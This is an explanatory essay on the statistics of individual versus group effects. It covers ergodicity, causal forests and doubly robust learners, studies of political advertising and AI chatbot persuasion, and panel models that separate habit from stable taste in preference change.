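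Lasting preference change violates the first requirement, stationarity, because someone whose taste drifts towards true crime has no constant mean. Unequal susceptibility violates the second, homogeneity. *Ergodicity in psychology* (Hamaker and Schuurman, 2025) notes that a process may still be close to stationary over a few weeks. The time span of a study therefore matters.

Homogeneity requires more than an equal effect on everyone. In an example from Hamaker and Schuurman, a drink reduces everyone's anxiety by the same amount. Yet in a survey on a single evening, people who have drunk more are more anxious, because those with higher average anxiety also drink more on average. So even if a chatbot affected everyone equally, comparing heavy and light users could give the wrong direction for the effect.

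How far people depart from ergodicity has to be measured. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, reanalysed six American and Dutch datasets in which researchers had measured the same people many times. In one, 78 people, 43 of them with an anxiety disorder or depression, rated their moods and worries four times a day for 30 days. With such data, researchers can correlate two ratings over time within one person, or across people on a single occasion, as a one-off survey would.

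Fisher and colleagues compared nine pairs of variables. In four pairs, all involving good and bad moods, the average correlation within people was close to the average between people, but in the other five the two differed. Depressed mood and worry correlated at 0.71 between people but at only 0.40 on average within them, and individual values ranged from −0.11 to 0.89. A therapist who relied on the between-person figure would expect worry and low mood to rise and fall together in almost any patient, but in some patients they hardly do.

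In all nine comparisons, the correlations varied more from person to person than from one survey to the next, with a standard deviation 2.09 to 4 times as large. The surveys in each dataset consisted mostly of the same people at different moments, so their results were bound to be similar, which inflates this ratio. The spread among individuals is better evidence that people differ. For mood and worry, it was 0.21 after Fisher and colleagues removed the carry-over from one rating to the next. With about 130 ratings per person, chance alone would produce a spread of roughly 0.08 if everyone had the same true correlation, so most of the variation appears to reflect real differences between people.

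Surveys of many people can also miss a relationship. Büchner, Ewert and colleagues (2024), in *On the importance of being clear about the level of analysis*, collected about 4,000 reports from 213 people, nearly all of them students, on how they were treating themselves at that moment. When people were kinder to themselves than usual, they also tended to be less harsh on themselves than usual (a correlation of 0.37). But people who were kinder on average were hardly any less harsh on average (a correlation of 0.04).

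### Social media and close friends

In data on media use, the association between people can also have the opposite sign from the association within one person. *Social Media Use and Friendship Closeness in Adolescents' Daily Lives* (Pouwels et al., 2021) surveyed 387 adolescents, aged 14 on average, six times a day for three weeks. They were asked whether they had used Instagram, WhatsApp or Snapchat in the past hour and how close they felt to their friends. Those who used WhatsApp more, or Instagram with close friends, felt closer to their friends on average. But a given adolescent felt slightly less close than usual after using either app.

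*Some socially poor but also some socially rich adolescents feel closer* (Pouwels, Valkenburg and colleagues, 2021), a second paper from the same project, reports the size of the reversal for social media use with friends. The correlation of such use with closeness was small in both cases, at +0.11 between adolescents and −0.05 within them. After an hour with such use, closeness was on average about 0.16 points lower on a scale from 1 to 7, but individual adolescents' responses differed widely.

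Adolescents with close friends have more people to write to, which would produce the positive correlation across adolescents even if the apps did nothing for friendship. The negative correlation within adolescents might mean that chatting online is a poor substitute for company, or that adolescents pick up their phones when their friends are not around. Neither correlation comes from an experiment, so neither shows what would happen if an adolescent used the apps less. The correlation within adolescents is at least based on the right comparison, between the same person's hours with and without social media.

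### The opposite error

Individual-level findings are not always more accurate than group-level ones. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* (2014) describes the opposite belief as common in epidemiology and traces it partly to Robinson's paper. Individual comparisons can mislead because people choose much of what happens to them, and those who choose something may already differ from those who don't. If an app reaches one city a year before another because of a technical delay, comparing the two cities may give a better estimate of its average effect than comparing users with non-users in either city.

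The effect of a recommendation on a whole population can also differ from the sum of its effects on individuals. Suppose a recommender tells one person about a quiet beach, and she goes and likes it. If a few hundred people got the same tip in a trial, they would come to like the beach more. If the platform then sent it to everyone, the beach would be packed and they might like it less than before. Preferences can also spread from user to user through the recommender, as in the model of Lankireddy and colleagues, and researchers who followed each person separately would attribute the resulting shifts to something else.

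Sociologists use the term "group effect" for cases where a characteristic of the group affects its members, according to *Assessing and adjusting for bias in ecological analysis using multiple sample datasets* (2025). Whether all of a teenager's classmates use an app may affect her as much as whether she uses it herself, and a study needs data on the class to detect that effect.

### When aggregate data are enough

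Aggregate figures are adequate when the question is about the group as a whole. A newspaper that wants to know how many people will read its local pages next year doesn't need to know whose interest grew. Similarly, a mean of 13.1 doesn't mislead anyone who only wants to know how interested the platform's present users are on average.

Group figures can be adequate for estimating an average effect if the groups that received the influence were chosen at random. For example, if a government randomly picks which schools receive a tutoring chatbot, and enough schools are included, school averages can show the average effect of offering the chatbot to a whole school. That effect includes whatever pupils pass on to one another. Without randomisation, area figures are safest when everyone in an area has the same exposure and the areas are otherwise alike, which is rare. Researchers often use area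 figures because no records link each person's exposure to that person's outcome.

Researchers disagree about when group results apply to individuals. Fisher and colleagues wrote that they do so only if the process is ergodic. Adolf and Fried (2019), in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, replied that this condition is stricter than necessary. If people differ only in ways that researchers can measure and adjust for, the rest of the pattern may still apply to individuals. In the drinking example, subtracting each person's own averages would be enough, because everyone responds to a drink in the same way. Adolf and Fried add that randomisation allows conclusions about the average person, provided the effect is stable over time. This is a fair objection to Fisher and colleagues' claim, but it doesn't help identify the people who respond unusually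 strongly.

Borsboom and Haslbeck defend group data on other grounds. A theory about what happens inside individuals usually implies something about how people will differ from one another, so a pattern between people can count for or against the theory even when it doesn't show how any one person will respond. Scientists learned that smoking causes cancer largely by comparing smokers with non-smokers, without following each smoker's body over time or assigning anyone to smoke, though they could not tell from these comparisons which smokers would fall ill.

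## Measuring which groups are moved most, and how large the differences are

A randomised trial can show which kinds of people an influence moves most if the researchers recorded participants' characteristics beforehand. It estimates the conditional average effect, meaning the average among people who share certain characteristics, because nobody can observe the effect on one individual. Methods for estimating it differ mainly in whether the researcher or an algorithm chooses the groups.

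### Naming the group in advance

In the simplest method, the researcher states before the trial which characteristic should matter, such as heavy use of a platform, and then fits this equation:

outcome = a + b × treated + c × heavy + d × (treated × heavy)

"Treated" is 1 for people who received the influence and 0 for the rest, and "heavy" is 1 for heavy users and 0 for others. The effect on other users is b and the effect on heavy users is b + d, so d, the interaction term, is the difference between the two effects. The coefficient c is the difference between heavy users and others without the influence. In the earlier recommender example, the rate of keeping a preference fell by 0.30 among heavy users and rose by 0.022 among the others, so b is 0.022 and d is −0.322.

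Researchers sometimes skip the interaction term and test each group separately, which can mislead. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot argued with people about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. Strong opponents moved 14.8 points towards a yes vote on a 100-point scale, and strong supporters moved 5.6 points towards a no. Both effects are statistically significant, but the difference between them falls just short of the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors. With only 99 opponents and 209 supporters, the 9.3-point gap has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 4.7.

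### Letting an algorithm find the groups

Naming groups in advance stops researchers from searching through subgroups until one gives a striking result, but it also means that they miss whatever they didn't think of. Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, developed the causal forest as a way to search widely and still get valid confidence intervals. A typical version has four steps:

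1. The algorithm draws a random sample of the participants and divides it into two halves.
2. In one half, it tries many ways of splitting people in two by a recorded characteristic, such as being over or under 40, and keeps the split that best separates larger effects from smaller ones. It then splits each of the resulting groups again, and so on, until the groups, called leaves, are small.
3. It uses the other half of the sample to estimate the effect in each leaf, by subtracting the control group's mean outcome from the treated group's.
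4. It repeats all this with many random samples, each of which produces its own tree of splits. A person's predicted effect is the average, over all the trees, of the estimates for the leaves that person falls into.

Hou and Fernández-Loría (2025), in *Honesty in Causal Forests*, give the score that decides between possible splits:

score = share in group 1 × share in group 2 × (effect in group 1 − effect in group 2)²

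Lopsided splits score low, so a small group of susceptible people is hard to find. Suppose an influence moves 2 per cent of participants by 0.28 standard deviations more than everyone else, and one recorded characteristic identifies them exactly. Splitting them off scores 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.28², or 0.0015. A characteristic that divides people into equal halves whose effects differ by only 0.08 scores slightly more. With 10,000 people in two equal arms, the best of 100 characteristics unrelated to the effect would typically score about 0.003 by chance alone.

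Step 3 uses separate data because the winning split usually wins partly by luck, and estimating the effects from the same people would repeat the exaggeration. Statisticians call this separation "honesty". The drawback is that each half of the data is used either to choose splits or to estimate effects, but not both. Across 7,500 benchmark datasets, Hou and Fernández-Loría found that honest forests could need up to 27 per cent more data to match the accuracy of forests that use all the data for both. The loss of accuracy is greatest when people's responses differ a lot, because an honest tree more often misses the characteristic that matters and then predicts that people are more alike than they are. Dropping honesty may therefore give better predictions for each user, but there is more reason to keep it when the aim is to find out whether users differ at all.

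### A doubly robust learner

The DR-learner, which Kennedy (2020) analysed in *Towards optimal doubly robust estimation of heterogeneous causal effects*, turns each person's data into a single score and then looks for patterns in the scores. It starts by using part of the data to predict three things from a person's characteristics X: the probability of receiving the influence, e(X), the outcome with the influence, μ(X,1), and the outcome without it, μ(X,0). People in another part of the data then get these scores, where Y is the outcome they actually had:

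score if treated = μ(X,1) − μ(X,0) + (Y − μ(X,1)) / e(X)

score if not treated = μ(X,1) − μ(X,0) − (Y − μ(X,0)) / (1 − e(X))

The last step is to predict the scores from X with a regression or any other method, and the predictions are the estimated conditional average effects.

Suppose the models predict that users of a certain kind keep a preference with probability 0.90 on the old recommender and 0.88 on the new one. A coin toss decides which recommender each user gets. A user on the new recommender who keeps the preference scores −0.02 + 0.12/0.5, or 0.22, and one who drops it scores −0.02 − 0.88/0.5, or −1.78. Neither score is a believable effect on one person, but if 88 per cent of the users on the new recommender keep the preference, their scores average −0.02, which is the right answer for the group.

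"Doubly robust" means that the average is right if either the probabilities or the predicted outcomes are right. In a trial, the coin toss fixes e(X) at 0.5, so poor outcome predictions add noise but no bias. With ordinary usage data, both may be wrong, but according to *Cross-Fitting and Averaging for Machine Learning Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2020), the extra error is at most about the product of the two models' errors, so two fairly good models can give a very accurate estimate.

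### Checking the predictions

Researchers can't check a predicted effect against one person's true effect, so they check the predictions on groups. They train the algorithm on part of the data and use it to rank everyone else from the smallest predicted effect to the largest. They then divide the ranking into bands, often five, and compare treated people with controls within each band. If the predictions capture real differences between people, the measured effect should rise from band to band.

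*Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (Chernozhukov et al., 2017) shows why the check is necessary. In one of its simulations, the true effect was zero for everyone, but a random forest predicted clearly different effects for different bands. A researcher who plotted only the predictions would have wrongly concluded that some people were susceptible.

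A related check scores the ranking with a single number. The researcher takes a top share of the ranking, say the top tenth, and subtracts the overall average effect from the average effect in that group. *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects* (2021) takes a weighted average of these differences over all possible shares. The score depends only on the order of the predictions, so an algorithm that predicts twice the true effect for everyone still does well.

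Passing such a check is good evidence that people differ. *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022) warns that algorithms can miss real differences when there are many characteristics and few people, so failing the check is weak evidence that there are no differences.

### How small a group a trial can detect

With two arms of equal size, the standard error of an estimated effect is about 2 × SD/√n, where SD is the standard deviation of the outcome and n is the number of people. The table applies this formula to a trial with 10,000 people and an outcome with an SD of 1. The last column gives the effect that a trial would detect four times out of five, which is 2.8 standard errors.

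| Group | People | Standard error | Effect usually detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Half of them | 5,000 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| A tenth | 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 2 per cent | 200 | 0.14 | 0.40 |

Suppose an influence moves the people in the 2 per cent group by 0.28 and has no effect on anyone else. It adds 0.02 × 0.28, or 0.0056, to the average effect, which is far too little to detect when the standard error is 0.02. Within the group, 0.28 is just under two standard errors, so a researcher who knew which 200 people to look at would still miss the effect about half the time. The estimates that reached significance would average about 0.39, because only the larger ones pass the threshold. Detecting the effect four times out of five would take 400 such people, and so a trial of 20,000.

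Checking by bands works less well here. Training the algorithm on half of the 10,000 people leaves 5,000, or 1,000 in each of five bands. Even with a perfect ranking, the top band would hold 100 susceptible people and 900 others, so its average effect would be 0.028, less than half the standard error of the estimate.

Comparing groups takes more data than measuring an overall effect. If the trial compares two halves of its participants, the standard error is 0.028 for each half's effect and 0.04 for the difference between them, which is twice the standard error of the overall effect. Detecting a difference as large as the average effect therefore takes four times as many people as detecting the average effect.

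### Many tests and different scales

If an influence affects none of 20 independent subgroups, a researcher who tests each one at the usual 5 per cent level has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5 per cent by 20, but a trial would then need about 38,000 people to detect the effect on the 2 per cent group reliably. A milder remedy is to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the results reported.

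Whether one group moves more than another also depends on the scale. Suppose an argument raises support from 50 to 60 per cent among undecided people and from 90 to 93 per cent among people who were mostly in favour. In percentage points, the undecided group moved more than three times as far. But on the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), which many statistical models use, both groups moved by about 0.4.

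A scale with a maximum also hides increases among people who start there. In the US trial by Lin and colleagues, people talked to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Trump supporters who had rated their likelihood of voting below the maximum of 100 ended up 4.0 points higher with the pro-Trump chatbot than with the pro-Harris one. For those who had started at 100, the difference was 0.8. This doesn't show that the second group was resistant, since their ratings could not rise.

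The choice of outcome can reverse which group looks easier to influence. In the same trial, the chatbots changed opinions of the candidates mostly among the other side's supporters, but raised the likelihood of voting mostly among their own side's supporters. The effect on how people would vote did not differ significantly between the two groups.

### Fifty-nine experiments with campaign advertisements

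Political scientists have long suspected that small average effects of campaigns hide large effects on particular people. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small*, tested this during the 2016 US presidential campaign. Over 29 weeks, they ran 59 experiments on national samples totaling 34,000 people, comparing 49 real campaign advertisements with a car insurance advertisement shown to the control group. Every experiment used the same design, so differences in method could not explain differences in results.

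The advertisements moved people's rating of a candidate by an average of 0.05 points in the intended direction on a five-point scale. The true effect varied across experiments, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.07 points. The effect on vote choice was 0.7 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. Responses hardly depended on whether people lived in a closely contested state, and Democrats, Republicans and independents did not differ detectably in how far they moved overall. Coppock and colleagues concluded that the small average was not the result of large opposing effects cancelling out.

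They also considered what would have happened if journals had published only the statistically significant results. Readers would have seen four. An advertisement in May seemed to backfire by almost half a point, and of three in October, one seemed to work by more than half a point and two seemed to backfire. The differences were mostly noise, but political scientists could have spent years trying to explain them.

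The evidence for uniform effects is weaker when people's party and the advertisement's content are considered together. Pro-Democratic advertisements moved Democrats by 0.106 points, while pro-Republican ones moved them by −0.026, which is indistinguishable from zero. Republicans showed no such pattern. Coppock and colleagues also estimated each advertisement's effect separately by people's party and by whether their state was contested. The standard deviation of the effects on ratings was 0.15, and a test rejected the hypothesis that they were all equal (p = 0.0002).

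The subgroup effects have a standard deviation of 0.15, which is large relative to their mean of about 0.06. If they follow a bell curve, about a third of them are negative, so some offsetting probably occurs, but few would be larger than about 0.35 points on a five-point scale. For vote choice, the estimated standard deviation was 2 percentage points, and the same test did not detect differences between the effects (p = 0.96), though that doesn't prove they were equal. The data are consistent with small offsetting effects and are evidence against large ones, at least for the groups tested. Coppock and colleagues did not measure personality, interest in politics or need for cognition (how much a person enjoys thinking hard), because they spent their budget on many short surveys instead of fewer long ones.

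### Persuasion in parallel

Coppock has since defended a broader claim, that persuasive information moves people in the same direction and by about the same amount, however far apart they start. A draft of *Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2019) distinguishes two versions. The strong version is that a message has exactly the same effect on everyone, which Coppock regards as false but close enough to the truth to be useful. The weak version is that backlash doesn't happen, meaning no message moves one group towards its position and another away from it.

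In one experiment, people read a newspaper article in which the Republican senator Rand Paul argued for a flat tax. Among about 1,000 people from an online labour market, Democrats and Republicans in the control group were over a point apart on a scale from 1 to 7. Among policy professionals, the gap was about 2.5 points. In both samples, members of both parties who read the article were between half a point and a full point more favourable to the tax than those who didn't, and the gap between the parties hardly changed.

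Coppock puts the usual effect of an article or video at about 5 percentage points, and finds that a third to a half of it remains after ten days. The draft also distinguishes being persuaded from liking the persuader. An argument with a relative at dinner may make someone furious but still slightly more favourable to spending on border security. People who mainly remember the anger would conclude that the argument had failed. The published version of *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) describes backfire as rare to nonexistent.

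Five political scientists discussing the book in *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023) largely accepted that backlash is uncommon, but questioned how much of politics the experiments represent. Coppock sets aside group cues (signals about which side holds a view), but Eunji Kim and John Sides suspected that most real political messages contain them. Jamie Druckman asked how common general messages still are now that campaigns target their audiences, and whether the main differences might come from context and dosage rather than the people.

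Sides pointed out that opinion on many issues has not moved in parallel, and that on some, Democrats and Republicans have drifted apart for years. Andrew Little saw no contradiction, since people who respond alike will still diverge if they see different information. Unequal exposure can therefore produce the trends Sides described without any difference in susceptibility. This is a good defence of Coppock's experiments, which give both parties the same message, but it also means equal responses in an experiment don't predict equal change outside it.

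Sides also asked whether the parties still move in parallel if both go in the same direction but one moves two or three times as far. Coppock answers in the book that equal shifts in underlying opinion can look unequal on a survey scale, as in the log-odds example. That may be true, but it makes the claim of parallel movement hard to refute, because many unequal results would be equal on some other scale.

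Coppock's experiments show that averages move in the same direction for young and old, Black and white, and more and less educated people. They don't show that everyone moves in that direction, because there could still be backlash among some members of each group.

### Conversations with AI

A chatbot can answer objections, so it might reveal differences between people that a 30-second advertisement doesn't. Its effects are also larger. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade most of them on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The typical set-up shifted opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, and by 15.2 points among people who had initially disagreed. If half the participants had initially disagreed,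 the rest would have moved by only about 3.6 points.

This difference between measured groups is large, partly because people who already agree have less room to move on the scale. It suggests that "about the same amount" describes Democrats and Republicans reading an article better than it describes opponents and supporters talking to a chatbot.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested personalisation. Some models received the person's initial opinion and reasons for it. Others had been trained on similar data that included age, gender and party, or used such data to choose between possible replies. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than 1 point.

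Personalisation helps only if different arguments work best on different people. Suppose Anna moves by 2 points whichever of two arguments she hears, and Bilal moves by 20 points whichever he hears. Choosing the argument to suit the person gains nothing, even though Bilal is ten times as easy to influence. The small gain from personalisation is therefore evidence against the idea that everyone is especially susceptible to particular arguments that today's methods can identify, but it provides little evidence about whether some people are easier to influence whatever argument they hear.

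Lin and colleagues looked more directly for differences between people, using causal forests on their Canadian and Polish trials. They included 19 characteristics in Canada and 18 in Poland, among them age, income, religious belief, politics and trust in AI. They estimated effects for people whose data had not been used to train the forests. Trust in AI mattered most in Canada, where people who trusted AI more moved further, and age mattered most in Poland, where older people moved less.

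Lin and colleagues rightly label these results exploratory. They called a characteristic important if the forest had split on it more than on the average characteristic. By that rule, some characteristics will nearly always count as important, even if the chatbot moves everyone equally. The version of the Canadian trial that they analysed this way had only 766 participants, whom they had to divide between training and testing. The characteristics that came out as most important also differed between the two countries, which is a little suspicious.

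Both trials compared people who had agreed to talk to a chatbot. One referee objected in the paper's *Peer Review File* that such people may be more open to a chatbot's arguments than voters in general, and asked for more analysis of which groups are most susceptible. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which might put some people more on guard than others.

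In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) preregistered their causal forests and corrected for multiple tests. In their two US trials, people wrote a story with an AI about how a policy would affect their lives. One trial (1,007 people) was about cuts to science funding, and the other (894 people) was about cyberattacks on satellites. Control groups read an expert's story on the same subject or wrote with the AI about something unrelated.

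Across both trials, nine links between a characteristic and the size of the effect were significant at the 5 per cent level. Only two remained significant after the correction, one in each trial, and both were for familiarity with the subject. People who knew less about the issue came to feel closer to it than people who knew more. In the science-funding trial, the stories also shifted the policy attitudes of people who knew less by 0.32 standard deviations compared with the expert's story, but hardly shifted those of people who knew more.

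Some of the other seven links look like chance. Greater personal distress went with a smaller effect in one trial and a larger effect in the other, though the two comparisons used different control groups. The link with age may not be chance. In both trials, older people came to feel less close to the issue than younger people, with the same estimate of −0.21 when compared with unrelated writing. Neither result was significant on its own after the correction, but two matching results are better evidence than one, and they fit the result from Poland. Age did not clearly predict how far people's policy attitudes moved.

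The boldest claim of unequal susceptibility comes from the Talk2AI project, in which 770 Italian adults each had four weekly conversations with one of four language models about climate change, misinformation or maths anxiety (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026, *Talk2AI*). Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) analysed the results in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*. Background, psychological traits and engagement together accounted for 34 per cent of the variation in how much people said their opinion had changed. Those who reported more change tended to trust language models more, be more agreeable and extraverted, and have a higher need for cognition.

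These results don't support the paper's title. Everyone in the study talked to an AI, so nobody knows how much change the same people would have reported after four weeks without one. Agreeable people may just be more willing to tell a researcher that they have changed their minds. In terms of the interaction equation, the analysis can't separate c, a difference that would exist without the AI, from d, a difference in the AI's effect. The link with trust in AI is the most credible because it also appeared in the Canadian trial, which compared randomly assigned groups.

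### Susceptible people whom these trials could have missed

The trials make it unlikely that a brief message strongly moves one large, easily measured group of adults in one direction and another just as strongly in the opposite direction. They do much less to rule out large effects on a few unusual people. In the advertising experiments, an average effect of 0.05 points would result if 2 per cent of viewers moved by a full point and everyone else by 0.03. If that 2 per cent were spread evenly across parties and states, the average effect would still be the same in each party and state.

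The spread of the ratings wouldn't reveal them either. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and people's reactions are unrelated to their initial ratings, those few viewers would raise the variance by less than 1 per cent.

If nobody moves the other way, a small average shift limits how many people can move a long way. Coppock's evidence against backlash makes that assumption more plausible. At most 5 per cent of viewers could have moved by a full point, or 9 per cent at the upper end of the confidence interval. The limit is looser for chatbots, where an average shift of 9.4 points would allow almost a third of people to move by 30 points each and everyone else not to move.

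Chatbots may also have become more persuasive since Hackenburg and colleagues ran their study, which used models available by May 2025. They estimated that using ten times as much computing power in training adds about 1.6 points to the average effect, but they did not test whether stronger models also widen the differences between people.

None of these trials included children or resembled months of daily use. Most gave people a single advertisement, article or conversation, and even Talk2AI stopped after four. Small differences between people can grow with repetition. Mira, the true-crime viewer in the earlier example, closed 39 per cent of the gap between her taste and the recommended one after 500 recommendations. Someone twice as sensitive would have closed 63 per cent if none of the effect faded between recommendations, yet no trial of this size could distinguish the two after a single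 recommendation. In practice, some of the effect does fade. A month after their conversations with GPT-4o, the British participants retained between 36 and 42 per cent of the original shift.

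## Estimating how one person's preferences change over time

Predicting where a user's preferences will end up requires a model of many successive transitions, because small differences between people can grow with repetition. Platforms have the records to fit such a model, often months of each user's choices. The simplest approach is to fit one set of transition probabilities to everyone's pooled records. This gives inaccurate estimates when people differ, and adding more users doesn't correct the error.

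### Habit or taste

Suppose that every week users choose between two kinds of programme, A and B. Half of them choose A with probability 0.9, and the other half choose it with probability 0.1. Nobody's taste changes, and last week's choice has no effect on this week's.

The share of users who choose A two weeks running is (0.9² + 0.1²)/2, or 41 per cent. Half of all choices are A, so A follows A 82 per cent of the time. By the same arithmetic, A follows B 18 per cent of the time. The gap arises because someone who has just watched A is more likely to be a person who likes A, but an analyst who fitted one model to everybody would mistakenly conclude that watching A makes people want more of it.

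Economists call it state dependence when a past choice or exposure itself changes later preferences. Fixed differences between people can produce the same pattern of choices even if no one's preferences change. Aguirregabiria, Gu and Luo (2018), in *Sufficient Statistics for Unobserved Heterogeneity in Structural Dynamic Logit Models*, trace the distinction to James Heckman's 1981 work. The distinction matters when predicting the effect of an intervention. If the platform offered only A for a week, the pooled model predicts that 82 per cent of users would choose A the week after. The true figure is 50 per cent, the same as without the intervention.

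The order of people's choices can reveal the mistake. The table lists each order in which users can choose A exactly twice in three weeks, with the share of users who choose in that order.

| Three weeks | True share | Pooled model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, B | 4.5% | 7.4% |
| A, B, A | 4.5% | 1.6% |
| B, A, A | 4.5% | 7.4% |

If tastes are fixed and habits don't matter, all three orders are equally common. If habits matter, people's choices of A bunch together.

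### Movers and stayers

Suppose half the users never switch between A and B, and the other half switch with probability 0.5 each week. The average switching rate is 25 per cent, so a pooled model gives everyone a 75 per cent chance of staying put each week. A user can be in their starting state after two weeks by staying twice or switching twice, so the model predicts that 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5 per cent, of users will be there. In the long run it predicts 50 per cent.

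The true figure is 75 per cent in both cases, because all the stayers and half of the movers are still in their starting state. The pooled model's two-week prediction is wrong because it averages people's switching rates before calculating two weeks of change. It should calculate the change for each person and then average the results. Its one-week prediction is exactly right, so a test on next week's data would not expose the problem.

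In 1955, Isadore Blumen, Marvin Kogan and Philip McCarthy studied how workers moved between industries. They found that more workers were still in their original industry after several periods than a single set of transition probabilities for all workers implied. A platform that applies one set of probabilities to all its users will underestimate how many will never change and how changeable the rest are.

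Hashem Pesaran and Ron Smith showed in 1995 that a similar bias affects outcomes measured on a scale. Suppose random events push users' interest in a subject up or down, and the interest then drifts back to its usual level. Half the users keep 20 per cent of any push from one week to the next, and the other half keep 90 per cent, so the average is 55 per cent. A pooled regression gives 78 per cent, because users who keep more of each push spend more time far from their usual level, and a regression gives more weight to people whose data vary more.

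The pooled model overestimates how much of a push remains after one week and underestimates how much remains in the longer term. Ten weeks after everyone receives a push of the same size, it predicts that an average of 9 per cent will remain. The true figure is 17 per cent, nearly all of it in the half who change back slowly. Pesaran and Smith's remedy was to fit a separate regression for each unit and average the coefficients, which works if each unit has a long record.

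### A separate model for each person

Fitting a separate model to each user avoids pooling, but most records are too short. *Dynamic Panel Multinomial Logit Models* (Dano, Honoré and Weidner, 2026) analyses 47,933 soft-drink purchases by 8,100 American households, in five categories of drink. A full transition model for one household has 20 free probabilities, because any of the five categories can follow each category, and the five probabilities for what follows it must add up to 1. The average household supplies fewer than five transitions from which to estimate them.

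A record also contains no evidence about situations the person has never been in. Someone who has always chosen A might come to like B after trying it, but this can't be predicted from their past choices, however many are recorded.

Short records make the estimates biased as well as noisy. Suppose someone chooses between A and B by tossing a coin each week for three weeks. Six of the eight possible histories have an A in the first two weeks. The share of those early As followed by another A is 1, ½, 0, 0, 1 and 0 in the six histories, which averages 42 per cent instead of 50. By symmetry, A appears to follow B 58 per cent of the time. An analyst who estimated each user's habit separately and averaged the results would therefore wrongly conclude that people tire of what they have just chosen, however many users the data included. Separate estimates from short records thus make habits look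 weaker than they are, which is the opposite of the bias from pooling users.

A compromise is to give each person a separate taste but assume that habit is equally strong for everyone. According to Aguirregabiria and colleagues, estimating everyone's tastes together with the strength of habit still gives the wrong answer in most such models if each person's record is short. Each additional user adds another unknown taste, so adding users does not remove the error that the taste estimates introduce into the habit estimate.

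Identifying changeable users is harder when they are rare. Suppose 10,000 users see the same feed. Each week, 200 changeable users each switch preference with probability 0.3, and the other 9,800 each switch with probability 0.1. If the platform selects everyone who has switched at least three times after ten weeks, it will select on average 123 of the changeable users and 688 of the others, so only 15 per cent of the people selected will be changeable. The platform also would not know whether the feed caused their switches, because they might switch just as often with a different feed.

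### Partial pooling

Partial pooling combines each person's own data with the group's:

estimate = w × person's own rate + (1 − w) × group mean

w = variance between people / (variance between people + chance variance of one person's rate)

The weight w is close to 1 for someone with a long record and close to 0 for someone with a short one. The method estimates the variance between people as the spread in their observed rates beyond what chance would produce. This requires at least two observations from many users, but nobody needs a long record, and the estimate for a new user is the group mean.

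In the example with 200 changeable users, the mean switching rate is 0.104. The true rates have a variance of about 0.0008, because 98 per cent of people have the same rate. After ten weeks, the chance variance in one person's observed rate is about 0.0092, so w is 0.08. The changeable users' estimates then average 12 per cent, although their true rate is 30 per cent. The average rises to 16 per cent after a year of weekly data and takes more than six years to reach 25 per cent. If half the users were changeable instead of 2 per cent, the average would reach 28 per cent after one year.

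Partial pooling pulls users' estimates towards the mean because this minimises the average squared error over all users. Most users with an unusually high observed rate are ordinary people who had an eventful few weeks, so lowering their estimates is correct. The estimates are good for forecasting totals, but researchers disagree about using them as measurements of individuals.

The formula works well when true rates roughly follow a bell curve, but badly when a small group differs sharply from everyone else. It would give a user who switched in nine weeks out of ten an estimate of 17 per cent, even though an ordinary user would almost never switch that often. Pulling estimates towards the mean of a smaller group, such as users of the same age, helps only if changeable users are concentrated in certain groups.

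### Cancelling out each person's taste

Fixed-effects methods don't estimate people's tastes at all. They compare histories in such a way that taste cancels out. Suppose person i chooses according to:

log-odds of choosing A = α_i + β × (1 if the last choice was A, 0 if it was B)

Here α_i is the person's taste for A, which may take any value, and β is the strength of habit, which is the same for everyone. Compare the histories A, A, B, B and A, B, A, B. Both begin with A, end with B, and have one A and one B in between. Dividing the probability of the first by that of the second gives:

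[P(A after A) × P(B after B)] / [P(B after A) × P(A after B)] = e^(α_i + β) / e^(α_i) = e^β

The answer is the same for every person, so counting the two histories over all users gives an estimate of β. In the example with fixed tastes, each history occurs in 0.81 per cent of users. The ratio is therefore 1 and the estimate of β is 0, which is correct because there is no habit. But the pooled model predicts that A, A, B, B will be 21 times as common as the other history.

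This comparison leaves out most of the data. Even with the same comparison repeated with A and B swapped, only about 32 of every 1,000 users in the example have one of the four useful histories in their first four weeks. The estimate of β from 1,000 users would have a standard error of about 0.35, so it could easily miss a moderate habit.

Prices complicate the comparison, because someone may switch drinks when one becomes cheaper. Dano and colleagues note that an earlier fixed-effects method required prices to be the same in two of the periods, which rarely happens. Their own method uses the fact that a household's tastes contribute the same total to the probability of its purchases, whatever their order. The ratio of the probability of the purchases in their actual order to their probability in a different order therefore depends only on habit and prices. From such ratios they derive equations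 that hold on average whatever a household's tastes, and solve them for the strength of habit. The method needs at least three choices after the first.

In the soft-drink data, 59 per cent of purchases were in the same category as the previous one. A standard model without separate tastes for each household gave habit coefficients between 1.5 and 2.5. With the new method, they fell to between 0.02 and 0.29. For cola, the new estimate implies that buying it last time multiplies the odds of buying it again by 1.15, compared with 4.6 in the standard model. The price coefficient was about −0.11 in both models. Most of the apparent habit was therefore stable taste, although the habit coefficients for three of the five categories are more than two standard errors above zero.

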